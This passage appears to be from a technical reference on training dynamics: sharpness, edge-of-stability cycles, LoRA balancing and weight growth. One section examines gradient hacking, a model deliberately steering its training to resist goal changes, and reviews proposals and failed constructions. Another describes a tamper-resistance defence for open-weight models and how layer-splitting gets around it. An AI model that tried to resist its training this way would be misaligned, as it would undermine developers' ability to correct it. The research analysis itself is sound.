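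With a suitable step size, high sharpness alone does not slow the training of this small model, because the gradients are larger too. It does slow training when there is something else to learn. Suppose we add a third parameter, c, with its own loss of ½c², and use half the largest stable step size from each starting point. From a = b = 1, c shrinks a thousandfold in 10 steps. From a = 10, b = 0.1, the same reduction takes 687 steps, because the sharp direction forces a small step size on every parameter. The imbalance between a and b therefore slows the learning of c, although it has no effect on the current output.

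Castin, Nadjahi and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced LoRA*, studied the matrix version of this example. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to fine-tune a language model. It leaves a large weight matrix fixed, adds the product AB of two thin matrices, and trains only A and B. Many pairs give the same product. When the problem is to match AB to a target matrix, the sharpness at a best solution is

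σ₁(A)² + σ₁(B)²,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value, the most that a matrix can stretch any input. For single numbers this is a² + b², as above. They proved that balanced pairs, with AᵀA = BBᵀ, have the best condition number, meaning the smallest ratio between the largest and smallest non-zero curvature. For deeper networks they proved only that balance minimises an upper bound on this ratio.

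The method rebalances A and B after every training step without changing AB. It improved results on language models, but mostly by small amounts. In fine-tuning on the instruction dataset Alpaca with matrices of rank 8, the final test loss was 1.350, against 1.352 for ordinary LoRA. On a mathematics dataset at rank 128, the training loss was 1.014, against 1.030. Ordinary training does nearly as well without balancing A and B, so any barrier the imbalance creates in these cases is low.

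Networks built from ReLU neurons have the same freedom. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so we can multiply its incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing what the network computes. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) uses this freedom to choose better starting weights. A single rescaling before training let a network reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data.

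*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes networks hard to train on purpose, to stop people from fine-tuning published models for harmful uses. The method multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of a few weight matrices by a large number, then inserts an extra layer that cancels the change. The model gives the same answers as before, but the curvature of its loss is much higher.

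They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter language model from which an earlier procedure had removed hazardous biological knowledge. Without the defence, fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate restored the knowledge in about 120 steps. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run broke down at every learning rate they tried, on average within 13 steps. Scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by at most one point, even with a multiplier of a billion. Moderate multipliers sometimes made training faster because they also enlarge the gradients.

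The same paper proves that, under standard assumptions about the data and the network, reparameterising the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without bound while preserving the function. An engineer who knows this can get around the barrier by splitting each layer into k layers, which reduces a largest singular value of M to M^(1/k). With k = 4, 10,000 becomes 10. The resulting model is about k times as large. Gradient descent does not add layers, so the search itself cannot get around the barrier this way.

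### Do low-loss paths remove the barriers?

Parameters that alter barriers matter less if large networks have few barriers. Researchers have repeatedly found paths of low loss between separately trained networks. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) presents an algorithm that reliably finds such paths between networks trained from different random seeds, and suggests that all the solutions SGD finds may lie in one connected region of low loss.

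The two-weight model shows why size helps. It has a second set of solutions in which a and b are both negative, such as a = b = −1. To get there from a = b = 1, a weight has to pass through zero, where the loss is ½, so a ridge separates the two sets. With a second neuron, the model becomes f = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. We can now lower a₁ and b₁ from 1 to 0 while raising a₂b₂ from 0 to 1, then lower a₁ and b₁ from 0 to −1 while bringing a₂b₂ back to 0. If we keep the sum of the two products at 1 throughout, the loss stays at zero.

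This is good evidence against high loss barriers between successful solutions, but it does not show that training can move freely. The algorithms that find the paths are usually given both endpoints, while gradient descent is not. Sharpness can also vary greatly along a path of constant loss. In the two-weight model, the loss is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, but the sharpness rises fiftyfold from a = b = 1 to a = 10, b = 0.1.

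Di Carlo and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks that shared their first k passes through the data and then continued separately. When k was small, the straight line between the finished networks crossed a region of higher loss. With a larger k, that region disappeared, but the curvature still rose in the middle of the line. They note that the low-loss paths their methods find may not be representative of all such paths.

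Most of these studies also connect one good solution to another, whereas a test for traps would look for a path from a failed run to a successful one. Failed runs occur in narrow networks. In *Tilting the playing field*, Ruiz-García, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to separate three interlocking spirals of points, and it classified only about 65 per cent of them correctly. When they changed the loss during training to emphasise each spiral in turn, the same network learned the training points almost perfectly. Better weights therefore existed, but ordinary training had not found them in 35,000 steps. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons succeeded without the changing loss.

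In that experiment the researchers altered the barriers to help the search escape. The difference between the two widths fits the idea that spare neurons open ways around barriers. Rosati and colleagues also considered trapping harmful fine-tuning in a minimum with high loss, but decided against it. The work they cite suggests that such minima are rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and that noise can carry training out of them.

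### Does training drive itself towards the barriers?

In the rescaling results, researchers chose the imbalance or corrected it. A loop needs training to increase the imbalance by itself, which cannot happen under gradient flow. In the two-weight model, a changes at the rate −(ab − 1)b and b at the rate −(ab − 1)a. Both a² and b² therefore change at the rate −2ab(ab − 1), so a² − b² stays constant. A run that starts at a = b = 0.5 ends at a = b = 1. A run that ends at a = 10, b = 0.1 has to start with a² − b² = 99.99.

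The same holds for each neuron in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Gradient flow conserves the square of the neuron's output weight minus the squared length of its input weights. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows that this conserved imbalance can affect which neurons learn a feature. In one example, the task is to learn a single feature, and eight neurons start with the same direction and equal contributions to the output. If all eight have the same imbalance, they share the feature equally. If one has a relatively large output weight and the other seven have the opposite imbalance, that one learns the whole feature and the others' contributions go to zero.

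The favoured neuron wins because it can change direction much faster. With Wang's imbalance of 32, his formula makes it turn about 65,000 times as fast as the other neurons at the start, given the same error. As it learns, it reduces the network's error. The other neurons need that error to learn, so they stop turning before they reach the feature. This resembles selection, because neurons compete and an early lead persists, but the network doesn't miss a better solution, since both versions reach the same final predictions with no remaining error. Wang doesn't discuss traps or demons.

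The conserved imbalance fully meets the regularity condition, because it will keep affecting the search in the same way. But conservation also prevents it from growing, so it can't take part in a self-reinforcing loop under gradient flow.

Finite steps change the imbalance in the two-weight model, but in the wrong direction for a loop. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − τ²(ab − 1)². Unless the steps are so large that training is close to breaking down, this factor is slightly below one, so the weights slowly become more balanced. Weight decay, a common method that shrinks all weights a little at each step, also reduces the imbalance.

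A more general obstacle is that the gradient doesn't push the weights in directions that leave the network's function unchanged. Di Carlo and colleagues point out that the loss has no slope in those directions. The rescalings that greatly alter curvature are all of this kind. A loop in a real network would therefore need either a parameter that changes the barrier and also affects the current loss, as the xⱼ do on DaemonicSigil's surface, or a push that is absent from gradient flow, such as the one by which finite steps can enlarge a network's weights.

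## Does gradient descent leave anything to exploit?

A broader objection to self-reinforcing loops is that gradient descent may be too thorough to leave anything to exploit. In 2023, the machine learning researcher Beren Millidge made this case against gradient hacking, in which a model would deliberately influence how training changes it. He argued that gradient hacking is extremely hard when a network learns from data it cannot influence, and probably impossible under idealised gradient descent. He had tried to build small examples by hand and failed, though he acknowledged that he might just not have been creative enough.

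The argument rests on five properties of gradient descent. It updates every parameter at once, moves in the direction of steepest descent, keeps no memory, uses only first derivatives, and measures the effect of infinitesimal changes. Evolution and random local search lack most of these properties, but the optimisers that engineers use also lack them to some extent.

### Every parameter, in the steepest direction

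At each training step, the backpropagation algorithm computes how sensitive the loss is to every parameter. Suppose one part of a network, H, corrupts the output of another part, X. In a single step, gradient descent adjusts the weights inside H and X, along with the connections into H, from H to X, and from X to the output. Each adjustment reduces the damage. Every part of H is subject to these updates as long as a differentiable path connects it to the loss.

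Evolution selects whole organisms, so a harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one on the same chromosome. Random local search can likewise keep a harmful change along with a useful one. If it keeps any random change that lowers the total loss, it will accept one that raises the loss by 1 in one place and lowers it by 3 in another. When the two effects come from different parameters, gradient descent makes the improvement without the damage.

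The difference is large in big networks. Among a million equally important parameters, a small random change that lowers the loss still moves nearly half of them in the wrong direction, while a small gradient step moves none of them that way. Millidge makes this point by contrasting gradient descent with optimisers that find some way downhill but not the steepest. His examples are genetic algorithms and a random sampling method called Metropolis–Hastings. Neither fits perfectly, because both can also go uphill, but both can accept harmful changes along with useful ones.

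However, a parameter can have a sensitivity of zero. In the two-weight model with loss ½(ab − 1)², both slopes are zero at a = b = 0, because backpropagation calculates each slope with the other weight held fixed, and changing either weight alone leaves the loss at 0.5. Raising both to 0.1 would lower it to about 0.49. Noise would soon push the search away from this point, but if a ReLU neuron's input is negative for every training example, its incoming weights get no gradient, and this can last for the rest of training.

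The steepest direction also depends on how one measures distance. Adam, a popular optimiser, rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 100 and another a steady gradient of 1, plain gradient descent moves the first a hundred times as far as the second, while Adam moves both about equally. For small steps of the same Euclidean length, Adam's step lowers the loss about 71 per cent as much as plain gradient descent's.

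Even the true direction of steepest descent is only the best choice for the next small step, so a series of such steps can still get stuck at a poor solution.

### Does the optimiser keep a memory?

Plain gradient descent chooses each step from the current gradient alone. Millidge concludes that a component that raises the loss now gets no credit for lowering it more later or for having lowered it in the past. Evolution does select for delayed benefits, such as the protection that inert code may give a program's descendants.

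In practice, most large networks are trained with optimisers that have a memory. Momentum adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each step. With a common setting, a gradient's weight shrinks by a tenth per step, so after ten steps it has about 35 per cent of its original weight.

Adam sets each parameter's step by dividing a running average of its gradients by the square root of a slower running average of their squares. Suppose a parameter's gradient stays at 1 for a long time and then drops to 0.01. With common settings, the slower average still reflects the old, large gradients thousands of steps later. The parameter moves at less than 2 per cent of its former pace after 1,000 steps, and at about 12 per cent after 5,000. If its gradient had always been 0.01, it would move at full pace. Two parameters with the same current gradient can therefore move at different speeds because their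 past gradients differed.

This makes the premise false for most real training, but it doesn't bring back bargaining. These optimisers store past slopes, not past losses, and the influence of each slope fades. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, approximate an optimiser with memory by one without. They replace the past parameter values in the update rule with the current ones and add a correction, which acts like a small change to the loss. For one simple form of momentum, *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025) extends the approximation to any precision. When each step uses all the data, the result is roughly plain gradient descent on a modified loss.

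The search goes downhill on the modified loss, which may slope in directions where the original loss is flat. The correction could therefore provide the kind of push that a loop requires and gradient flow lacks. Depending on the optimiser, it may push towards barriers or away from them. Cattaneo and Shigida find that memory in AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, works against regularisation, the pressure towards solutions that do well on new data. They find no such effect in Lion, a newer optimiser, and suggest this is why Lion's solutions generalise better.

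### No information about cliffs

A first derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimally small change, so it contains no information about a sharp rise in loss a short distance away. Millidge counts this as a protection against tripwires. A tripwire can work in evolution because evolution tries out mutations in real organisms. If nearly every mutation in a gene kills the organism, the mutants leave no offspring and the gene stays as it is. Gradient descent doesn't test a change before making it, so it would step into the region of high loss and then follow the new gradients to repair the damage.

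Wentworth draws the opposite lesson from the same property. Millidge sees it as a defence against threats, but in Wentworth's story it is the imperfection that keeps gradient descent from finding the drop behind the bump.

The gradient describes how the error changes over an infinitesimal step, but training takes finite steps. In the two-weight model, the error grew when the steps were too large for the curvature, which cannot happen under gradient flow. Curvature therefore affects where real training can go, even though the update rule never calculates it. Researchers have measured this effect in neural networks.

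Millidge also argues that better optimisers would be safer, because methods that use curvature move faster through regions where gradient descent is slow. A commenter on *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, an analysis by Richard Ngo, similarly proposed running such methods occasionally to remove whatever gradient descent misses. Both arguments are hard to reconcile with the claim that using only first derivatives is a protection. Using curvature can also send an optimiser the wrong way. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature to predict where the slope will be zero, and jumps there. Near the top of a hill shaped like −½x², gradient descent moves downhill, while Newton's method jumps to the summit.

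### Clipping, batches and slow regions

Millidge lists four features of gradient descent in practice that may leave something to exploit where ideal gradient descent would not: gradient clipping, minibatches, regions of bad curvature, and parts of a network that block gradients. Not all of these are departures from the ideal.

Clipping, which caps the length of the gradient so that one extreme batch cannot wreck the network, is a clear departure from following the gradient exactly. With a cap of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent moves a weight by at most 0.001 per step, so moving it by 10 takes at least 10,000 steps, however much the change would reduce the loss. A cap on the total length also makes each parameter's update depend on the other parameters' gradients. If one parameter has a gradient of 1,000, the cap makes the whole update about a thousand times smaller,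 even for parameters whose own gradients were modest.

When training uses minibatches, clipping can reverse the direction in which a parameter moves. Suppose nine batches in ten give a parameter a gradient of 1 and the tenth gives −20. The average is −1.1, so the parameter should increase. If clipping limits every gradient to a length of 1, the average becomes 0.8, so the parameter decreases and the loss rises.

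Millidge worries that the gradients of different examples in a minibatch might cancel out, but gradient descent on the full dataset averages over examples too. If the gradients cancel over all the data, the loss has no slope at that point, and the search is behaving as it ideally should. Minibatches do add sampling error, which can influence where the search settles.

Regions of slow progress exist even in the ideal case of gradient flow. For example, a network that should output 1 might produce its output with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number z into the range from 0 to 1. At z = −10 the output is about 0.000045, which is almost as wrong as it can be. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope is about equally small, and gradient flow needs about 22,000 units of time to bring z up to 0. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it needs about 11. A component can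 therefore add a lot to the loss and still change very slowly, because the size of a gradient descent update depends on the slope of the loss, not its height. Adam would shorten the wait, because it enlarges the updates of parameters whose gradients have been small.

The last item on the list covers operations with no useful slope, such as rounding to a whole number, and places where engineers stop the gradient on purpose. Weights that affect the loss only through such an operation receive no gradient. Millidge is somewhat reassured that engineers know where these operations are. They can also record when clipping occurs and estimate the curvature. He thinks only cancellation across batches would be hard to detect.

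### Attempts to build a gradient hacker

Hubinger's original example was a model that fails badly if its goal has changed. He thought the model would never have to fail, because the high loss from failing would create a ridge in the loss landscape that keeps gradient descent from changing the goal.

One difficulty is that a smooth loss cannot slope upwards in both directions from the same point, so if a tiny increase in a parameter raises the loss, a tiny decrease must lower it. A penalty for larger changes in either direction therefore does not affect the gradient at that point. ReLU networks have kinks where the loss can rise on both sides, but these are isolated, and a finite step will usually land beside them.

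Ngo examined what would happen if training kept favouring a change that the model resisted by failing. If the failure begins at a sharp threshold, the gradient pushes the parameter towards it until a step crosses it. The model then fails, the parameter bounces back, and the cycle repeats. If the penalty rises gradually, the parameter settles where the penalty balances the benefit, and the model keeps failing slightly. In both cases the resistance increases the loss, so the gradient favours weakening it.

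In a toy version, training wears the resistance away. Let x be the change that training favours and k the strength of the penalty, and let the loss be −x + ½kx². When k is 10, x settles at 0.1. But k is also a parameter, and the slope of the loss with respect to k is ½x², which is positive, so gradient flow lowers k. After about 670 units of time, k has fallen to 1 and x has risen about tenfold. Ngo was less sure about a capable and determined model, which might be hard to train out of such a commitment.

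Hubinger replied that he was mainly concerned about models whose loss is already almost perfect. The loss then no longer pushes the model to change, so the model has to resist only random drift. Ngo doubted that this case matters much, because real-world tasks are too complex for models to score perfectly and developers can always set harder ones. By November 2022 Hubinger no longer endorsed his original example, but his reply still reveals a gap in Millidge's argument, because the five properties describe how gradient descent responds to a slope and offer no protection where the loss is flat.

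In *Gradient hacking*, Ngo later wrote that the disagreement was about whether a model can create new local minima. He thought a model might steer its training for a while, but that gradient descent would eventually change the parameters responsible unless a local minimum kept them in place.

Nobody in these discussions produced a convincing example. A commenter on Hubinger's proposal trained a digit classifier to make one particular mistake while leaving no gradient to correct it. Further training corrected the mistake anyway, though the commenter had not tried very hard. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises a long discussion at EleutherAI, an open research group, whose members found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. Their recurring problem was that training also changes the parts of the network meant to steer the training.

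In *Challenge*, Larsen and Kwa (2023) posed the question as a mathematical problem about gradient flow on a fixed dataset. They asked for a point in a network's parameter space with three properties: the loss is lower somewhere else, training returns to the point from anywhere nearby, and the network computes the gradient of its own loss. Wentworth suggested starting with an ordinary local minimum, which has the first two properties, and adding a part that computes the gradient but doesn't affect the output. Larsen called this cheating. Another commenter pointed out that training would not return the added part's weights to their original values after a small change, so the point would lack the second property.

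The exchange helps distinguish traps from gradient hacking. A trap under gradient flow is easy to construct, but nobody has shown a network whose knowledge of its own training helps create one. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) argues that gradient hacking would be hard for current models under supervised fine-tuning, where they learn from fixed pairs of questions and answers. It does not extend this conclusion to the many other methods used to train modern models.

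### Can a model change its own landscape?

In *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, the AI researcher Leo Gao pointed out that, when the training data are fixed, the loss is a fixed function of all the parameters together. Changing the weights moves the network to a different place on the loss landscape but doesn't change the landscape itself, although people in this debate often describe models as changing it. A slice of the landscape can change, where a slice is the loss as a function of some parameters with the others held at their current values.

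The same distinction applies to growing barriers. On DaemonicSigil's surface, the hills get taller in the slice the search is moving through, because that slice depends on the current xⱼ. The full seventeen-dimensional surface doesn't change during the run.

Gao concluded that a gradient hacker would need one of three things: a local minimum that suits it, something that keeps training from reaching a local minimum, or a loss function that changes during training. The same three conditions can be used to classify undesigned loops. Gao suspected that very poor local minima are unlikely in practice, because they are rarer in high dimensions and SGD seems to favour solutions that generalise well. But the proofs that gradient descent converges rest on strong assumptions, and one assumption Gao cites excludes ReLU networks. Developers also often stop training large models before they converge,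 to save computation, so a region of slow progress may delay training long enough to matter.

The loss function does change in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each update alters the future states and rewards the model learns from. Millidge explicitly excludes this case from his argument.

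### Loops that only go downhill

Millidge's argument concerns a component that works against the loss, but an undesigned loop can grow while lowering the loss. Suppose a search rests at x = 0, with a bump of height s at x = 1 and lower loss beyond it. Suppose also that s is useful elsewhere in the network, so the loss falls by 0.1 for each unit that s rises. The bump adds nothing to the loss at x = 0, so gradient flow raises s by 0.1 per unit of time. Gradient descent therefore builds the barrier while lowering the loss, even though all five of Millidge's properties hold exactly.

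Under gradient flow, though, raising the barrier makes no difference, because the search could not have crossed even a tiny one. The added height matters only if noise, momentum or a finite step could have carried the search over the barrier while it was low. A loop that works by raising a barrier therefore depends on these departures from gradient flow.

A loop can steer even an exact, memoryless search that always moves in the steepest direction. On DaemonicSigil's surface, such a search could follow the deepening valleys to a place where several ridges cross, and stop there. Millidge's premises don't rule this out, since every step lowers the loss.

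Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, and most training losses cannot fall below zero. If the loss starts at 2, a component can face a slope of 0.1 or more for at most 200 units of time in total, because by then the loss would have reached zero. For a slope of 0.001, the limit is 2 million units. Under ideal gradient descent, strong pressure against a component therefore cannot last long, but weak pressure can last longer than any training run. Practical optimisers loosen even the limit on strong pressure, because clipping can delay or reverse a correction.

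## What happens when steps and numerical precision are finite?

Computers take finite steps and round almost every number, and both create feedback that gradient flow lacks. Finite steps keep training out of places where the loss curves too sharply. They also make some weight vectors longer, which slows training. Rounding errors can accumulate until a run fails. The grades for these effects are this reference's own and don't come from the papers that describe them.

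### The sharpest valley a step can handle

Researchers in this area write the step size as η instead of τ. In a valley with loss ½Sx², the slope at x is Sx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. As in the two-weight model, the search closes in on the minimum only if the curvature S is below 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, S must be below 20. If S is 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the search jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but still gets closer. If S is 21, the factor is −1.1, and the jumps grow more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

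In a network, the sharpest direction sets this limit, so according to classical theory, training works only where the sharpness stays below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that the sharpness instead tends to rise during training ("progressive sharpening") until it reaches 2/η. It then hovers around that value, at the "edge of stability", while the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run.

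Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) give a typical example in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches, on part of CIFAR-10. The step size was 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200, and the sharpness reached it after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the loss rose. The sharpness suddenly dropped below the threshold, which made the swings die away and kept the run from breaking down. This cycle repeated, and by about step 3,600 the curvature in a second direction had also reached the threshold.

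### Why the swings do not run away

On a quadratic loss, the swings would grow forever because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a network the curvature varies from place to place, and the cubic term of the loss describes how. Let w̄ be the centre of the swings, u the sharpest direction, and x the current displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is roughly

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

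The first term is the ordinary gradient at the centre. The term xSu moves the search back and forth, and it cancels over time because x keeps changing sign. The last term, which comes from the cubic part of the loss, does not cancel, because x² is positive on both sides. It points towards higher sharpness, and gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the swings push the search towards lower sharpness. Researchers call this self-stabilisation.

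A loss with two parameters is enough to show the whole cycle:

L = ½yx² − 0.01y.

This example is simplified from Berthier (2026), *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*. The valley floor is at x = 0 and slopes down as y increases. Because y is also the curvature across the valley, the valley narrows on the way down. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1y and adds 0.001 − 0.05x² to y.

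While x is tiny, y rises by 0.001 per step. Suppose x is one millionth when y reaches 20. The swings in x start to grow, but they are so small that y keeps rising for almost 500 more steps, to about 20.5. By then the swings have reached a size of 0.14, where 0.05x² equals 0.001, and y stops rising. They continue to grow to about 0.75, temporarily raising the loss by more than 5 and pushing y down to about 19.5. The swings then shrink, and y starts to rise again. Berthier's full example has extra terms that damp the cycle, so y settles at the threshold.

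*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) describes this cycle with equations of the same form as the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. Sharpness corresponds to the prey and grows when the swings are small. The swings correspond to the predators, growing when sharpness is high and then reducing it. Over a full cycle, the sharpness averages 2/η, and the squared size of the swings averages 2r/(ηc), where r measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness and c is the squared length of ∇S. In the two-parameter example, r is 0.001 and c is 1, so the average squared size is 0.02, which again corresponds to swings of about 0.14.

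This feedback limits itself, because higher sharpness leads to larger swings, which lower the sharpness. But it can still trap the search. In the two-parameter example, the loss along the valley floor keeps falling as y increases, so there are always better points beyond y = 20, but the search cannot stay there. The trap depends entirely on the step size. Halving the step size to 0.05 moves the threshold to 40, and the search continues down the valley.

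### Does the edge of stability hold training back?

Real networks have many other directions in which to make progress. To predict where training goes at the edge of stability, Cohen and colleagues average out the swings. The average of x is zero, but the average of x² is some positive number σ², so the centre follows

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

The value of σ² is unknown at this point. But in experiments the sharpness stays near 2/η, so σ² must be just large enough to stop it from rising. This gives

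σ² = −2⟨∇S, ∇L⟩/‖∇S‖²,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product of two vectors. In the two-parameter example this is 0.02, as before. They call the resulting path the central flow. It is what remains of gradient flow after removing the part of its motion that would raise the sharpness above the threshold, so training slides along the boundary instead of crossing it.

The loss at the centre still cannot rise, but it may fall more slowly. When one direction is at the threshold, the rate drops by a fraction cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the downhill direction and the direction in which sharpness rises fastest. Training slows by a quarter at 60 degrees and stops at zero degrees, as on the floor of the two-parameter valley. Training therefore gets stuck at the edge of stability only in the special case where every direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness.

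The swings can even make movement easier for optimisers that adjust their own step sizes, whereas a loop that raises barriers would make it harder. Cohen and colleagues found that the swings steer RMSProp (essentially Adam without momentum) towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps.

The central flow is quite accurate on small image-classification tasks. In the vision transformer experiment, it stayed close to the real run while gradient flow drifted far from it, and the predicted σ² matched the measured size of the swings. Regis and Chewi compared several such models on three types of network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and all the models stayed more than ten times closer to the real run than gradient flow did. In a longer run, the error rose about tenfold when a second direction reached the threshold and about twofold when a third did, but the central flow was still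 more than ten times closer than gradient flow. They also extended the central flow to Adam. With a common momentum setting, the threshold is 38/η for a version of sharpness that accounts for Adam's rescaling.

The central flow assumes that the swings adjust immediately to the sharpness. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, drops this assumption and gives separate equations for the centre of the swings, their direction and their size. The size x follows

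dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x,

so the swings need time to grow after the sharpness crosses the threshold. This delay lets the sharpness overshoot, as in the two-parameter example, and the central flow misses it. Marion tested the model on a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, with between 293,000 and 661,000 parameters, and it reproduced the overshoot in all of them.

Edge Flow also suggests how to avoid the spikes in loss that follow an overshoot. In Marion's simulation on a small network, the spikes shrank when the swings started out larger, because the swings could then respond sooner. Similarly, in the two-parameter example, the overshoot falls from about 0.5 to about 0.3 if x is one thousandth instead of one millionth when y reaches 20. Marion suggests that a little noise along the sharpest direction might therefore steady large training runs, but he has not tested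 this at scale.

These models fit well, but the theory behind them is incomplete. Berthier conjectures that the central flow emerges when the valley walls are very steep compared with the slope of the floor. He considers the supporting evidence strong, but notes that the prediction fails in some artificial examples. Wang and Garg (2026), in *Mirror Descent at the Edge of Stability*, studied a generalisation of gradient descent that measures distance differently from place to place. A suitably adapted sharpness still hovers slightly above 2/η, but the cubic term no longer matches the gradient of this sharpness, so the usual argument does not fully explain why it stays there.

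### Why does the sharpness rise?

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops rising near 2/η, but not why it rises in the first place, which matters more for Wentworth's idea. The loss is flat along the rescalings that change curvature without changing a network's output, so gradient flow does not drive them. In progressive sharpening, by contrast, the steps that reduce the loss also raise the curvature. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) states that a small gradient step on the loss L raises the sharpness S when −⟨∇L, ∇S⟩ is positive.

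Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, built a network small enough to show why this can happen. It has two inputs and three weights, and its output is

α(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂).

The correct output is x₂. The other input, x₁, is irrelevant but varies much more, as the background colour of a photograph might. To learn the task, the network has to bring αβ₂ up to 1, which training does by raising both α and β₂. But a larger α also makes the output more sensitive to β₁, the weight on x₁. The sharpness of the loss is always between λ₁α² and 1.12λ₁α², where λ₁ is the variance of x₁, so it rises as the network learns to use x₂.

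They proved that this network goes through the full cycle. With a step size of 0.1 and suitable starting weights, the sharpness climbs past 23.7, then falls back below 20.1, and never exceeds 47.1. The loss eventually goes to zero. The proof requires capping the size of β₁ at every step, which ordinary gradient descent does not do.

For a while, the sharpening in this model is self-reinforcing by the definition used here, because a larger α makes β₂ grow faster and a larger β₂ makes α grow faster. This loop would occur even under gradient flow. It is harmless because it moves the network towards the right answer and ends when the error is gone.

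Sharpening can have other causes. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, given certain starting weights and a step size η of at least 0.9, the sharpness of a small classifier rises until it crosses 2/η. It rises because some training examples move closer to the boundary between the two classes, where the loss curves more. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) finds that uneven noise across the labels causes sharpening in networks without nonlinearities.

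*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that proofs of sharpening exist for deep linear networks, but that nobody has a quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear ones. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), sharpening is greater with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches, while the effect of width is less consistent.

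Training moves towards sharper regions of the loss landscape by itself, but the step size limits how far it goes. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) treats this sharpening as a property of the landscape, and reports no progressive sharpening when the step size was so large that the sharpness settled below its starting value.

### Weights that lengthen and slow the search

Finite steps affect weights differently when their overall scale does not matter. For example, if we double all the weights feeding into a batch normalisation layer, the standardisation cancels the change, so only the direction of the weight vector w affects the loss.

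The loss has no slope along w, because moving along w changes only its length. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to w. A step perpendicular to a vector always makes it longer, just as walking along a tangent to a circle always takes you away from the centre. By Pythagoras's theorem,

‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + η²‖∇L‖².

Under gradient flow, the length would stay constant. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* attributes such conserved quantities to continuous symmetries in how a network uses its parameters. Finite steps break the conservation and always change the length in the same direction.

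Longer weights also slow the search. If w is twice as long, the gradient is half as large, and a step of a given size turns w through a smaller angle. The effective step size is therefore η/‖w‖².

Suppose w starts with length 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradient always has length 1/‖w‖. Let N = ‖w‖². Each step adds 0.01/N to N, so N² grows by about 0.02 per step. After 5,000 steps, N² is about 101 and N is about 10. The effective step, 0.1/N, has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.01, even though the learning rate hasn't changed.

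The growth in w's length slows, because smaller effective steps add less length. The effective step size falls tenfold in about 5,000 steps, but takes nearly 500,000 steps in total to fall a hundredfold. The search never stops completely, because the total angle through which w turns keeps growing without limit. That angle is about 90 radians after 5,000 steps, compared with 500 if the length of w had stayed constant.

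Even so, the growth in the weights can make it harder for the search to leave a valley. In the earlier waiting-time calculation, a search facing a barrier five times as high as the noise scale was certain to escape, after about 148 units of time on average. Suppose one unit is one step, and the noise scale shrinks in proportion to the effective step. If the noise also keeps the gradient at length 1/‖w‖, the chances of escape at each step add up to only about 0.16, so about 15 per cent of runs ever leave. The longer the search stays, the longer its weights become and the less likely it is to escape, even though the growth slows down.

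The norm of the weights grows in whichever valley the search is in and stays large if the search escapes, so this growth does not select for one valley over another.

Weight decay stops the lengthening. If it shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where λ is the strength of the decay, the squared length falls by about 2ηλN while the gradient step adds η²/N. The two balance when

N² = η/(2λ),

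and the effective step is then √(2ηλ). With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, N settles at 10 and the effective step at 0.01. With λ = 0.05, N stays at 1 and the effective step at 0.1. So weight decay stops the hold from tightening further, but a weak decay stops it only after the search has already become ten times slower.

Lengthening w is also a simple form of self-stabilisation. Doubling the length of w makes the valleys around it twice as wide, which reduces the curvature to a quarter. If the sharpness is 30 when N is 1, it falls to 20 when N reaches 1.5. Above the threshold, the swings produce large gradients, which lengthen w and lower the sharpness. Near the threshold, this lengthening is the push that the cubic term predicts. Marion counts losses with this scale symmetry among the few settings where researchers have analysed the edge of stability mathematically.

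### Rounding errors that add up

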